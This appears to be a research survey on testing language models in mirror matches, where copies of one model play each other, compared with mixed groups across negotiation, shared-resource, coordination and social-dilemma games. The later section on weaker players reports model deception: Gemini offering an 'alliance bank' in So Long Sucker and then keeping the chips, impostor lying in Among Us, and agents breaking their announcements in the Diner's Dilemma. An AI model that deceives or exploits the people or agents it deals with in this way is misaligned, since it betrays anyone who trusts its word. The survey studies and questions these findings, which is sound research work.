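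Asking the model to randomise may not be enough. *Playing games with Large language models* (2025) reports that model outputs were often very biased when the prompt asked for randomness. Newer models may do better, and an evaluator can check by asking for the same random choice a hundred times in separate conversations. Reasoning about the other player may not help either, because, as *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out, an agent that tries to predict its own copy ends up with the same uncertainty it started with. In that study's tests on the cooking game Overcooked, identical agents acting only on what they could see all went to the same station, and none of them prepared the ingredient it needed.

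There are several ways to break the tie:

- The copies can use an outside source of chance. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) let each model instance decide whether to roll a die and with what weights. In two runs with 81 instances on a grid, conflicts between neighbours eventually fell to zero.
- They can exchange random numbers. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes players who each broadcast a random string of bits and then use the order of the strings to divide the roles. Without randomness, identical players in identical positions would also send identical messages.
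- The setup can include a visible difference, such as a player number or a different starting position.

Each of these makes the task easier, so the evaluator has to decide whether the test should measure coordination without help. Every model should get the same help.

Copies may agree out of habit, which *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calls primary monoculture, or because the game rewards agreement, which it calls strategic monoculture. An evaluator can tell the two apart by offering the same options three times: with no reward for matching, with a reward for matching, and with a reward for differing. A model that gives its usual answer all three times is not responding to the incentive.

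### What changes when a model learns whom it faces

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when the prompt says they are playing themselves. In their game, each of two players receives 10 points per round for 20 rounds and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally between the players. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point contributed, so each does best individually by keeping everything, but both do better if both contribute than if neither does.

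In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each player's prompt called its opponent either "another AI agent" or by the player's own name. No model actually played itself, so GPT-4o, for example, was told it was playing GPT-4o when its opponent was Sonnet 4. Each player was also told to prioritise collective welfare, told to maximise its own payoff, or given only the rules. The two players' instructions could combine in nine ways, and each pair of models played 100 games of each combination under each description, or 1,800 games per pair.

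The second study repeated the design but reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of their opponent every round, and stopped asking for their reasoning. The reminders had seemed to make Sonnet 4 suspicious, and its output in one game included a complaint about the "SEVENTH reminder". The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when the prompt used the model's own name.

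| Model | Both collective, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the name made collective players less generous and selfish players more generous. The table shows that in the second study most of the effects shrank to a fraction of their former size, and three of the eight changed direction. This suggests a bigger change than Long and Teplica describe, since they consider the second study's results broadly consistent with the first's, only slightly weaker.

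The wording of the second study may also account for some of the difference. The version without a name used more competitive language, describing a game "against another AI" and mentioning "your opponent", while the version with a name described a game "with" the named model.

Only the third study used mirror matches. Four real copies of a model played together, all with the same instruction, for 50 games per instruction and description. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when the prompt used its name, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The third study used both larger groups and real copies, so it can't show which change reversed the effect with the collective instruction.

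The name may matter because of what it implies about the other player's choices. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a correlated copy of itself. The paper concludes that models that appear to recognise themselves are responding to how similar they expect the other player's choices to be, not to its identity. This could explain why the name effects are so unstable, since a name doesn't specify how similarly the other player will act and each model has to guess.

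Kundu and colleagues varied the expected similarity directly. Their main test was a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if a model expects the other player to make the same choice with probability s and to defect otherwise, it expects 2s points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperation looks better when s is above one half.

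The prompt gave a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and each of nine models made ten decisions at each score. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in seven of its ten decisions, and never cooperated at 100%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of similarity is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way. If two models are compared in mirror matches and are told that they face copies of themselves, one may therefore cooperate more because of how it reasons about copies, not because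 it is more cooperative in general.

### Wording the prompt and choosing a control

The main results should come from a prompt that gives the players the same information they would have in actual use. If that information wouldn't include the other player's identity, the prompt should refer only to "another player". The players may still make assumptions about who it is. When Kundu and colleagues showed models another model's answers and reasoning, the models generally judged it to be very similar to themselves, even on a difficult exam where the answers often differed. Copies that exchange messages could also judge each other to be similar.

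If the prompt mentions the copy, it should be specific about how the players are alike. Kundu and colleagues first told models that they were "X% similar" to their opponent, and the models interpreted this in at least three ways: as similar style or values, as a correlation between answers, or as the chance that both players were sampling from the same distribution. The final wording referred to how the two players reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. It also said that each player was trying to maximise its own points and that the other player could see the same information.

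A suitable text for a mirror match would be: "The other player is a separate copy of the same model. It can't see your reasoning. Each of you is trying to maximise your own points. The other player sees this message too." The control should keep the last three sentences and replace the first with "The other player is another AI agent." Any wording such as "opponent" or "partner" should be the same in both versions. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* told every copy that it faced the same model and had no control without this information, so it can't show how much of the coordination depended on being told.

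Comparing these two prompts gives the total effect of mentioning the copy, but explaining that effect requires further controls, because even raising the subject of similarity can change behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B almost always defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. They sometimes cooperated when they were told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

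| Description of the other player | What a comparison with "another AI agent" shows |
|---|---|
| A separate copy of the same model | The total effect of mentioning the copy |
| A different model, identified by name | Whether naming any model has a similar effect |
| An unnamed agent that usually makes the same choices | Whether expected similarity is enough |
| A copy of the same model that often makes different choices | Whether identity matters without expected similarity |

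Some of these descriptions would be false in a mirror match. In a one-round game with simultaneous moves, the evaluator can avoid deceiving the tested model by using a real opponent that fits the description and recording only the tested model's choice. That choice depends only on the prompt, because the model makes it before seeing how the opponent plays.

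## What mirror matches have found about capability

The clearest evidence comes from studies that use one model and change one thing about it in every seat, such as its scaffold or reasoning setting. Most studies compare different models instead.

### A scaffold for both negotiators

Zhu and colleagues made both kinds of comparison with one exercise, a job offer negotiation. One copy of a model plays the recruiter and another plays the candidate. They exchange messages for up to six rounds to settle the salary, bonuses, start date, location, job assignment and benefits such as holidays. Each side has a private scoring rule and a fallback if the talks fail. Their interests conflict on some issues and coincide on others, so they can increase their combined score by finding concessions that matter little to one side and a lot to the other. The deal's efficiency is the measure of this joint outcome.

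For a human baseline, 23 pairs of business-school students negotiated the same offer and averaged 87.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Thirteen models played 20 mirror matches each. Without a scaffold, GPT-5 averaged 96.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and Grok 4 94.3%, each plus or minus about 3 points, and all three did significantly better than the students. Four models were statistically indistinguishable from the students, and six were significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the six, averaged 80.0% with a margin of only 1.2 points, so its copies seem to have reached much the same mediocre deal almost every time.

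In the second condition, both copies had the modules for tracking the negotiation and planning the next move. Six of the 13 models improved significantly, five now beat the students, and none did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 hardly changed because they had little room to improve.

The table covers the six models that improved. Its last column is a recalculation that counts every run without a verified deal as zero.

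| Model | Gain among verified deals (percentage points) | Verified deals without scaffold | Verified deals with scaffold | Change if other runs count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | +10.7 ± 3.5 | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10.6 ± 5.3 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | −24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.3 ± 3.5 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | +14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +9.2 ± 3.7 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | +8 |
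| GPT-4.1 | +8.9 ± 4.6 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | −1 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | +7.7 ± 5.8 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | +6 |

The published averages must leave out the unverified runs. With the scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached verified deals in 12 of 20 runs, so its average could be at most 60% if the other eight counted as zero, but the reported average is 86.0%. If unverified runs count as zero, the scaffold raises the averages of three of the six models, barely changes GPT-4.1's and lowers the averages of the other two. Zero may be too harsh, since two copies of a model can agree on a good deal and then record it inconsistently.

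The weights, seats and scenario stayed the same, so the scaffold caused the difference between the two conditions. It is less clear whether planning caused it. The planning prompt includes advice to trade what matters little to the model for what matters a lot to the other side, which is how negotiators increase the total. Some of the gain may come from this advice rather than from planning.

In a further test, 12 of the models had only the module that tracks the negotiation. Three improved significantly, compared with six when they had both modules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with tracking alone but not with the full scaffold, so adding the planner doesn't help every model.

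The result is also limited to models that can already do the task fairly reliably. To enter the study, a model generally had to reach a valid deal that left both sides better off in all six of its unscaffolded mirror matches on this same job offer. Only 20 of 149 candidates passed. Luck played some part in the selection, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time, as ERNIE 4.5 later did, passes such a test only about 26% of the time.

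### Reasoning on and off

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, in *The Price of Thought*, switched the model's own reasoning on and off for both players. They used three games:

- Deal or No Deal, the item-splitting game that Liao and colleagues also used, with 40 setups. In half of them, the prompt asked each player to maximise its own score, and in the other half to maximise the sum.
- Clean Up, with 27 setups. Each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must talk until their grids match.
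- Air Balloon Survival, with 36 setups. The players have to agree which items to keep on a sinking balloon. There is a weight limit, and neither knows how much the other values each item.

Every model played the same setups in English, German and Italian. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games the model completed within the rules multiplied by the average quality of those games. In Deal or No Deal, for example, quality depends on how close the players came to the best achievable result.

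| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 | Setting |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 | Setting |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 | Setting |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 | Setting |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 | Separately trained versions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 | Separately trained versions |

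Only the first four rows show the effect of turning on reasoning in the same model. For Qwen, the researchers compared an "instruct" version with a "thinking" version, and for Llama, they compared the ordinary model with one that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The weights also differ within these two pairs, which produced the largest gain and the only loss.

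The results table gives no confidence intervals. Each average covers 103 setups in three languages, so gains of 24 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance, but Nemotron's 4.4-point gain could be.

For the three commercial models, reasoning on both sides clearly improved the score, but the improvement could reflect either better agreements or fewer broken rules. A model that completes 60% of its games with a quality of 90 scores 54, and so does one that completes 90% with a quality of 60. Deal or No Deal gives players no second chance after a formatting error, so avoiding these errors could raise the score even if the agreements were no better.

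The two models' gains also came from different games. In English, reasoning raised GPT-5's score in Deal or No Deal from 32.3 to 87.9. Claude 4 already scored 90.1 in that game without reasoning and gained only 4.3 points. Almost all of Claude's improvement came from Air Balloon Survival, where it rose from 26.2 to 83.8. An evaluator who used only one of these games would have concluded that reasoning helps one model a great deal and the other hardly at all.

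Language made less difference. GPT-5 gained 32.7 points in English, 37.0 in German and 24.6 in Italian. The open models nearly always reasoned in English even when they negotiated in another language, while Claude 4 mostly reasoned in the language of the game.

Reasoning raised GPT-5's cost by nearly 400% according to the paper's abstract, but the results section says the cost was almost four times as high, which would be an increase of about 300%. The abstract also reports that reasoning improved the score by 31.4%, but that is the difference in points, and the improvement relative to the score without reasoning is 51%. GPT-5-mini finished only two points behind GPT-5 and cost much less.

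Hakimov and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have harmed the Llama model. They also used GPT-5 to look for loops in the models' reasoning traces, where the same thought or action appears at least three times. It found loops in 34.3% of the Llama model's traces and 60.3% of Qwen's. Since Qwen did well, loops alone can't explain the Llama model's low score.

### Sharing a fishery

Comparisons between different models go back at least to GovSim, a simulation of a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model live off the same resource for 12 months. In the main scenario, the resource is a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery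 collapses.

Suppose the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* in total. The stock in the next month is 2(*h* − *x*), up to the limit, so it doesn't shrink as long as

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, which means *x* ≤ *h*/2

If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month (10 tons each) indefinitely. The two joint outcomes are how long the fishery survives and its efficiency, which is the total catch divided by the 600 tons this policy would yield over 12 months.

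The researchers tested 15 models in this scenario and in two others with the same arithmetic, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river. They ran each model five times per scenario. GPT-4o kept the resource alive for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Their average survival times were 9.3 months (± 2.2), 6.9 (± 2.9) and 6.6 (± 2.6). The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. All three clearly outlasted the weakest models, including Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, whose resource collapsed after one month in every run.

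These models are now old, but the study remains useful because it measured capability separately. Each model answered four sets of 150 questions about the simulation. The best predictor of survival time was a test in which the model chose a sustainable harvest alone, and scores on it accounted for 92% of the variation between models. This is better evidence that capability plays a role than a ranking by release date or size. However, at least eight of the models survived for less than two months on average, so the correlation depends heavily on the few that lasted longer.

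An experiment that kept the model the same gave better evidence of why agents overused the resource. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the sustainable limit and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Average survival rose by four months. Many of the models could evidently hold back once they knew the limit, which suggests that they had failed to work it out or hadn't thought to try. But the added sentence also hints at what the agents ought to do, so the experiment can't separate a lack of understanding from a lack of restraint.

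### Repeating the experiment, and changing the story

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo survived every run, and the smaller models from the original study again collapsed within two months. Of the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run and GPT-4o-mini collapsed after one month.

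Three runs are enough to tell a model that nearly always survives from one that nearly always collapses, but not to make finer distinctions, since a model that survives half the time would survive all three runs one time in eight. Models that survive equally long can also differ in efficiency. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both lasted 12 months, but GPT-4o's efficiency was 59% and GPT-4 Turbo's was 100%, because the GPT-4o agents caught far less than they safely could have.

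Curvo and colleagues then changed the scenario but kept the same mathematics. Five housemates had to remove accumulating rubbish, at some personal sacrifice, before the house became unlivable. The researchers tested eight of the models that had failed the fishing scenario, and five of them, including GPT-4o-mini, survived all 12 months in every run.

The change of story should have made little difference if the fishery measured only whether a model can manage a shared resource. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that the agents sharing a house discussed taking turns, as real housemates do, which never happened in the fishery. Another possibility is that models tend to do as much as they can of whatever job the prompt describes, which destroys the lake when the job is fishing but saves the house when the job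 is cleaning. Whichever explanation is right, a collapse in the fishery is weak evidence that a model lacks a general capability for cooperation.

The same study mixed models in the fishery. The table gives the average survival time with its standard deviation.

| Agents | Months survived | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5% |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 ± 0.0 | 79.9% |
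| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 ± 4.9 | 35.9% |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0% |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 19.7% |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 16.7% |
| 5 GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0% |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 26.9% |

The mixed groups help explain why GPT-4o-mini failed with its own copies. The averages for the group of copies imply that each of the five caught 20 tons in the first month, a fifth of the fish in the lake. They therefore emptied the lake before the discussion in which they could have corrected their overfishing. In a group with four DeepSeek agents, GPT-4o-mini also overfished at first, but some fish were left. When a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, GPT-4o-mini agreed and reduced its catch.

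DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo performed almost identically in mirror matches. With one GPT-4o-mini in the group, four DeepSeek agents still lasted the full 12 months, while four GPT-4 Turbo agents lasted less than four. The difference is large, but it is based on very few runs. The paper describes five runs for each new experiment, but it lists only three runs for the group with three DeepSeek agents, and the reported survival rate of 0.3 is consistent with survival in one of three runs.

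A second replication, by Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. They found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more compute. This agrees with most of the results from Hakimov and colleagues, although here the models differ in their training and not only in a setting.

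### A trading economy

*SidConArena* makes the comparison in a more complicated game, based on the board game Sidereal Confluence. The players control species with different resources. In each round, they trade, use "converters" to turn some resources into more valuable ones, and make secret bids for colonies and technologies. No species produces enough to run all its converters, so everyone can gain from trade. *SidConArena* measures how much value the players have added by the end of the game.

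GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best when the same model played every seat, and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. The paper charts the spread of the scores, but its main text doesn't give the scores or the number of these games. It acknowledges that chance events in the auctions and unequal starting positions can affect individual games, and that larger tournaments would make the rankings more robust. The result is best read as a rough ordering of these models.

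The paper concludes that stronger models do better, but GLM-4.7 performed poorly despite being fairly recent. The paper takes this as a sign that the game tests a separate set of skills, such as valuing resources and planning investments. That may be right, but if a model's strength is also judged by its score in the game, no result could contradict the conclusion. Measuring the relevant skills separately, for example with question sets like those of Piatti and colleagues, would avoid this problem.

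The paper also reports that agents overpaid for ships, the currency used in the auctions. In one trade, GPT-4o-mini gave up goods worth 3 for a ship worth 1. The paper attributes such examples to self-play, but this trade was with a DeepSeek model, so it can't have come from a game with one model in every seat. In another example, an agent with a scarce item accepted the first reasonable offer, although a second buyer was interested. When both buyers are copies of the seller, this passivity may barely reduce the group's total, because the value the seller loses goes to another copy. A joint score can therefore miss a weakness that would lose the agent a lot of value against a harder bargainer.

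### Do stronger models cooperate better?

These studies support a fairly modest version of the claim. Strong models usually did well with their own copies, and weak ones often failed completely, but among the models in between, results followed capability less regularly. In the job-offer exercise, o4-mini, a reasoning model on its high setting, averaged 78.0% (± 4.0), no better than the 80.5% (± 3.1) of GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. Both did significantly worse than the students. The Llama model with reasoning training did worse than the ordinary one, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found no consistent advantage for larger models in coordination games.

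The type of game probably matters more than these exceptions. In most of the games in this section, a player that thinks further ahead has a reason to cooperate even if it cares only about its own score. A good trade benefits both negotiators. In the fishery, five copies that each catch 10 tons a month end the year with 120 tons apiece, while five that split the lake immediately get 20 each. Some of the games instruct both players to maximise the joint result. Better play in such games shows that a model is good at finding and carrying out a mutually beneficial plan, but not that it would accept a loss to benefit the group.

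In the common-pool game that Long and Teplica used, a player who contributed a point got only 0.8 points back. A model that reasons carefully may notice this and keep its points, and a group of its copies would then earn less than a group of more naive players. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a study based on GovSim, cites *Corrupted by Reasoning*. According to that paper's full title, reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Such a result would be compatible with the fishery findings, because the two games reward foresight differently. A direct test would switch reasoning on and off for all copies of the same model in both games, with enough runs to detect an improvement in one and a decline in the other.

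## Where mirror results fail to predict play between different models

Every player in a mirror match has the same ability, habits and way of reading messages. This removes four possible effects of pairing different models: a strong player exploiting a weak one, players following incompatible conventions, players understanding the same message differently, and a player favouring others that resemble it. All four are part of the pairing effect in the outcome equation. How much they matter depends on the game, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

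### Exploiting a weaker player

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players put coloured chips on piles and try to capture the piles, and a player with no chips left drops out unless someone donates one. Players can form alliances, but only one can win, so the winner eventually has to turn on its allies.

In January 2026, a researcher used the game to test Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives the results of 146 games that mixed the four models. Players could send messages in some of these games but not in others. In another 16 games, four copies of Gemini played one another. The results of these mirror matches come from the researcher's forum post, which was not peer-reviewed.

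In the mixed games, Gemini sometimes offered to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank" and return them later. It then declared the bank closed and kept the chips. The experimenter counted 23 mentions of the bank in games against the other models and none in the mirror matches. The Gemini copies instead talked about a "rotation protocol" for taking fair turns, which they mentioned 377 times, or about 24 times per game.

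The experimenter concludes that Gemini exploits weaker models but cooperates with equals that it expects to cooperate in return. If that is right, a developer who tested Gemini only against itself would miss its most troubling behaviour. But replacing three Geminis with three other models changes the opponents' identity, strength and behaviour at once, and any of these could explain why Gemini played differently.

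The opponents' identity seems the least likely explanation, because the quoted messages address players by colour and Gemini may not have known which models it was facing. The opponents' strength is more plausible, because a bank is only worth proposing to players who might hand over their chips. One person who played against the models reported that Kimi was repeatedly wrong about who held what, and claimed that players were out when everyone was still in the game.

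The opponents' behaviour could also be enough to explain the difference. GPT-OSS made 156 alliance proposals in the mixed games and Gemini made 23, so Gemini often faced a player that kept proposing alliances. In a mirror match, one copy proposes taking turns and the other three, which might have made the same proposal, accept. This explanation doesn't require Gemini to judge whether the other players are its equals.

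Changing one of these factors at a time would separate the explanations:

| Gemini's opponents | What the match would show |
|---|---|
| Three copies of Gemini, which the prompt describes as other models | Whether identity matters |
| Three copies of a different model that plays equally well | Whether equal strength is enough for cooperation |
| Three copies of Gemini with a much lower reasoning setting | Whether weak play invites deception |
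| Scripted players that agree to take turns but play badly | Whether cooperative behaviour protects a weak player |

The counts also call for caution because one use of the scheme can produce several mentions, so the 23 mentions may come from only a few games. The 16 games without any mentions are compatible with a true rate as high as one game in five. A search for the phrase would also miss deception described in other words. In the forum report, each copy won about a quarter of the mirror games, which is the average expected of identical players in equivalent seats however they treat one another.

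The win rates in the mixed games also don't show how much the deception achieved. Games with three chips lasted about 17 turns, and games with seven lasted about 54. The table gives the win rates that Apart Research reports for each type of game.

| Type of game | Gemini | GPT-OSS | Kimi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chips, silent | 9.3% | 67.4% | 4.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 chips, with messages | 34.9% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
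| 7 chips, silent | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| 7 chips, with messages | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In games with messages, Gemini's win rate rose from 35% in short games to 90% in long ones. The forum report instead compares the 90% with Gemini's 9% in short silent games, and concludes that simple tests underestimate a model's ability to deceive. Gemini also won 70% of the long silent games, in which it couldn't propose a bank or anything else, so it could evidently beat these models without deceiving them in words. The percentages and the total number of games imply that neither seven-chip condition had more than about 30 games.

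Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to kill the crew and players hold meetings to vote out suspects, provides better evidence about deception. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports more than 8,700 games in which the agents had to state their beliefs at fixed points in the meetings. These statements show more directly than phrase counts whether a lie worked. Impostors were generally worse at deceiving a different model than a copy of themselves, so mirror matches overstated how well they could deceive other models.

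The two findings are compatible, since a model could attempt deception more often against other models and still succeed less often. Mirakhor also found that ratings based on wins correlated only weakly (0.22) with impostors' skill at deception, so a high win rate is poor evidence that a model deceives well, in mirror matches or elsewhere.

### Conventions that only copies share

Copies can do well together by relying on signals that no one else would understand. In the card game Hanabi, for example, agents trained by reinforcement learning around 2020 scored about 24 out of 25 in two-player games with their own copies, according to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. The paper cites Hu and colleagues (2020) for the finding that such agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners.

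The private conventions behind this drop are arbitrary. For example, a hint about red cards could mean either "play your newest card" or "play your oldest card". Either code works if both players use it, so two training runs can end up with opposite ones. If there were ten equally good codes and each run ended up with one at random, two runs would match only one time in ten. The mirror score is equally high for every code, so it does not show whether two runs will match.

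Mirakhor found the same problem in agents that learn Hanabi from recorded games. They scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with other agents, because each followed only the conventions it had learned from its data. To fix this, Mirakhor sorted the recorded games by convention, trained a specialist in each, and then trained another agent to play with all the specialists. This agent coordinated well with unfamiliar partners and did about as well with people as a leading method.

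In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, mixed teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the two mirror results, and there is no sign that Grok confused its partners. In teams of five, Grok raised the score by about 1.7 points while taking only a fifth of the turns. If every seat contributed equally, it would have added only 0.7 points, a fifth of the 3.6-point gap between the two models. This comparison is rough, because the 3.6-point gap is an average over all team sizes and the study normally ran ten games per team size.

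The results may differ because the two kinds of agent get their conventions from different places. An agent that starts from random play has to invent its signals. Language models learn from human writing, which includes advice on how to play Hanabi, and o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini probably learned much the same advice. Both models also used the same scaffold, which had each player record what it thought every other player knew about their own cards, so some of their shared conventions may have come from the prompt.

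The level of play may be another reason. To score 24, a team's members must read almost every hint exactly as intended. Teams that score between 11 and 15 lose many of their points to more basic failures, such as losing track of the game, so an unfamiliar partner has less to disrupt. As language models approach the scores of experienced human players, about 18 to 23, they may depend more on precise conventions. The risk would be greatest if developers trained them by self-play, which the researchers suggest as a next step for their own Hanabi model.

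A different pair of models could also have clashed, so results from one pair can't show that differences in how models play are harmless. The researchers noticed that models with identical instructions played quite differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two of the team's lives, while Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing any.

### One message, two readings

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mirror groups with mixed groups in six games, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Five agents played ten rounds in each run. In each round, every agent privately wrote a plan, announced a choice to the group in turn, and then made its actual choice, which could differ from the announcement. They ran each of the 18 mirror conditions and 108 mixed conditions 20 times.

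Mirror results most clearly failed to predict play between different models in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10 to the person who eats it, while a cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5. If everyone orders cheap dishes, each person gets 5 − 2 = 3, and if everyone orders expensive ones, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. But if only one person switches from cheap to expensive, that person gets a meal worth 5 more and pays only 6/5 = 1.2 more, a gain of 3.8, while each of the others loses 1.2.

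The table gives average payoffs per round. In the mixed groups, the lone agent announced first.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the others | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Llama | – | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 5 GPT | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 Claude | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.10 |
| 1 GPT, 4 Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 2.91 |
| 1 Claude, 4 Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
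| 1 Claude, 4 GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama did best in the mirror groups, with 2.99, but worst when it was the only Llama in a group. A user who chose Llama for its mirror result and placed it with four GPTs would get 0.82, while a fifth GPT in its place would get 2.00.

The rules guarantee that the group averages fall between the mirror results. Each cheap dish adds exactly 1 to the group's total, whoever orders it, so the average must lie between 2 and 3. The mirror groups fail to predict how the total is split between different models, because in a mirror group every share goes to the same model.

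The payoffs also reveal what the players ordered. Let *q* be the share of rounds in which the lone agent chose the cheap dish, and *p* the average share for the other four. Then

group total = 10 + *q* + 4*p*

lone agent's payoff − payoff of each other agent = 5(*p* − *q*)

The second equation holds because everyone pays the same share of the bill, so payoffs differ only by the 5 points of extra enjoyment. For one Llama among four GPTs, the total is 10.30 and the difference is −1.55, which gives *q* ≈ 0.31 and *p* ≈ 0. The mirror groups failed to predict both the models' choices and their payoffs. The lone Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds, compared with about 99% for Llamas among their own copies. GPT always ordered the expensive dish in mirror groups, but a lone GPT among four Llamas chose the cheap dish about two-thirds of the time when it announced first and almost never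 when it announced last.

Shi and colleagues think the payoffs are uneven because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that bind no one and don't directly affect payoffs. The payoff gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, so the other models didn't need time to learn how to exploit Llama.

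This explanation is plausible, but the mirror groups don't fit it well. Llama copies broke their announcements in 98.4% of cases by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. GPT copies broke theirs in 96.7% of cases by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. If Llamas took announcements as commitments, each would have expected its four copies to order expensive dishes. But the Llamas rated one another's trustworthiness at 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, and still ordered the cheap dish.

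The researchers also measured how often an agent's choice matched another agent's announcement. Llama matched GPT's announcements 52% of the time and GPT matched Llama's 43%, as the explanation predicts. But Llama matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, and Claude matched Llama's 80%. The measure has a basic flaw, because an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match everyone who announces it, even if it ignores every message. A better test, which Shi and colleagues suggest for future work, would tell all the players what an announcement means. If the payoff gap then disappeared, the likely cause would be that the models had interpreted announcements differently.

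Claude and GPT each earned a payoff of 2.00 when playing together, the same as in their mirror groups, but their honesty changed. GPT deceived its own copies in about 97% of cases, while a lone GPT that announced first among four Claudes was deceptive in only 21%. Similar payoffs in mirror and mixed groups therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour.

In the other games, mixed groups could do better or worse than both mirror groups. The table gives some examples, all with the lone agent announcing first.

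| Game | Mixed group | Mirror averages | Mixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link | 1 Claude, 4 GPT | Claude 5.00, GPT 0.62 | 1.51 |
| Weakest Link | 1 Llama, 4 GPT | Llama 2.44, GPT 0.62 | 0.24 |
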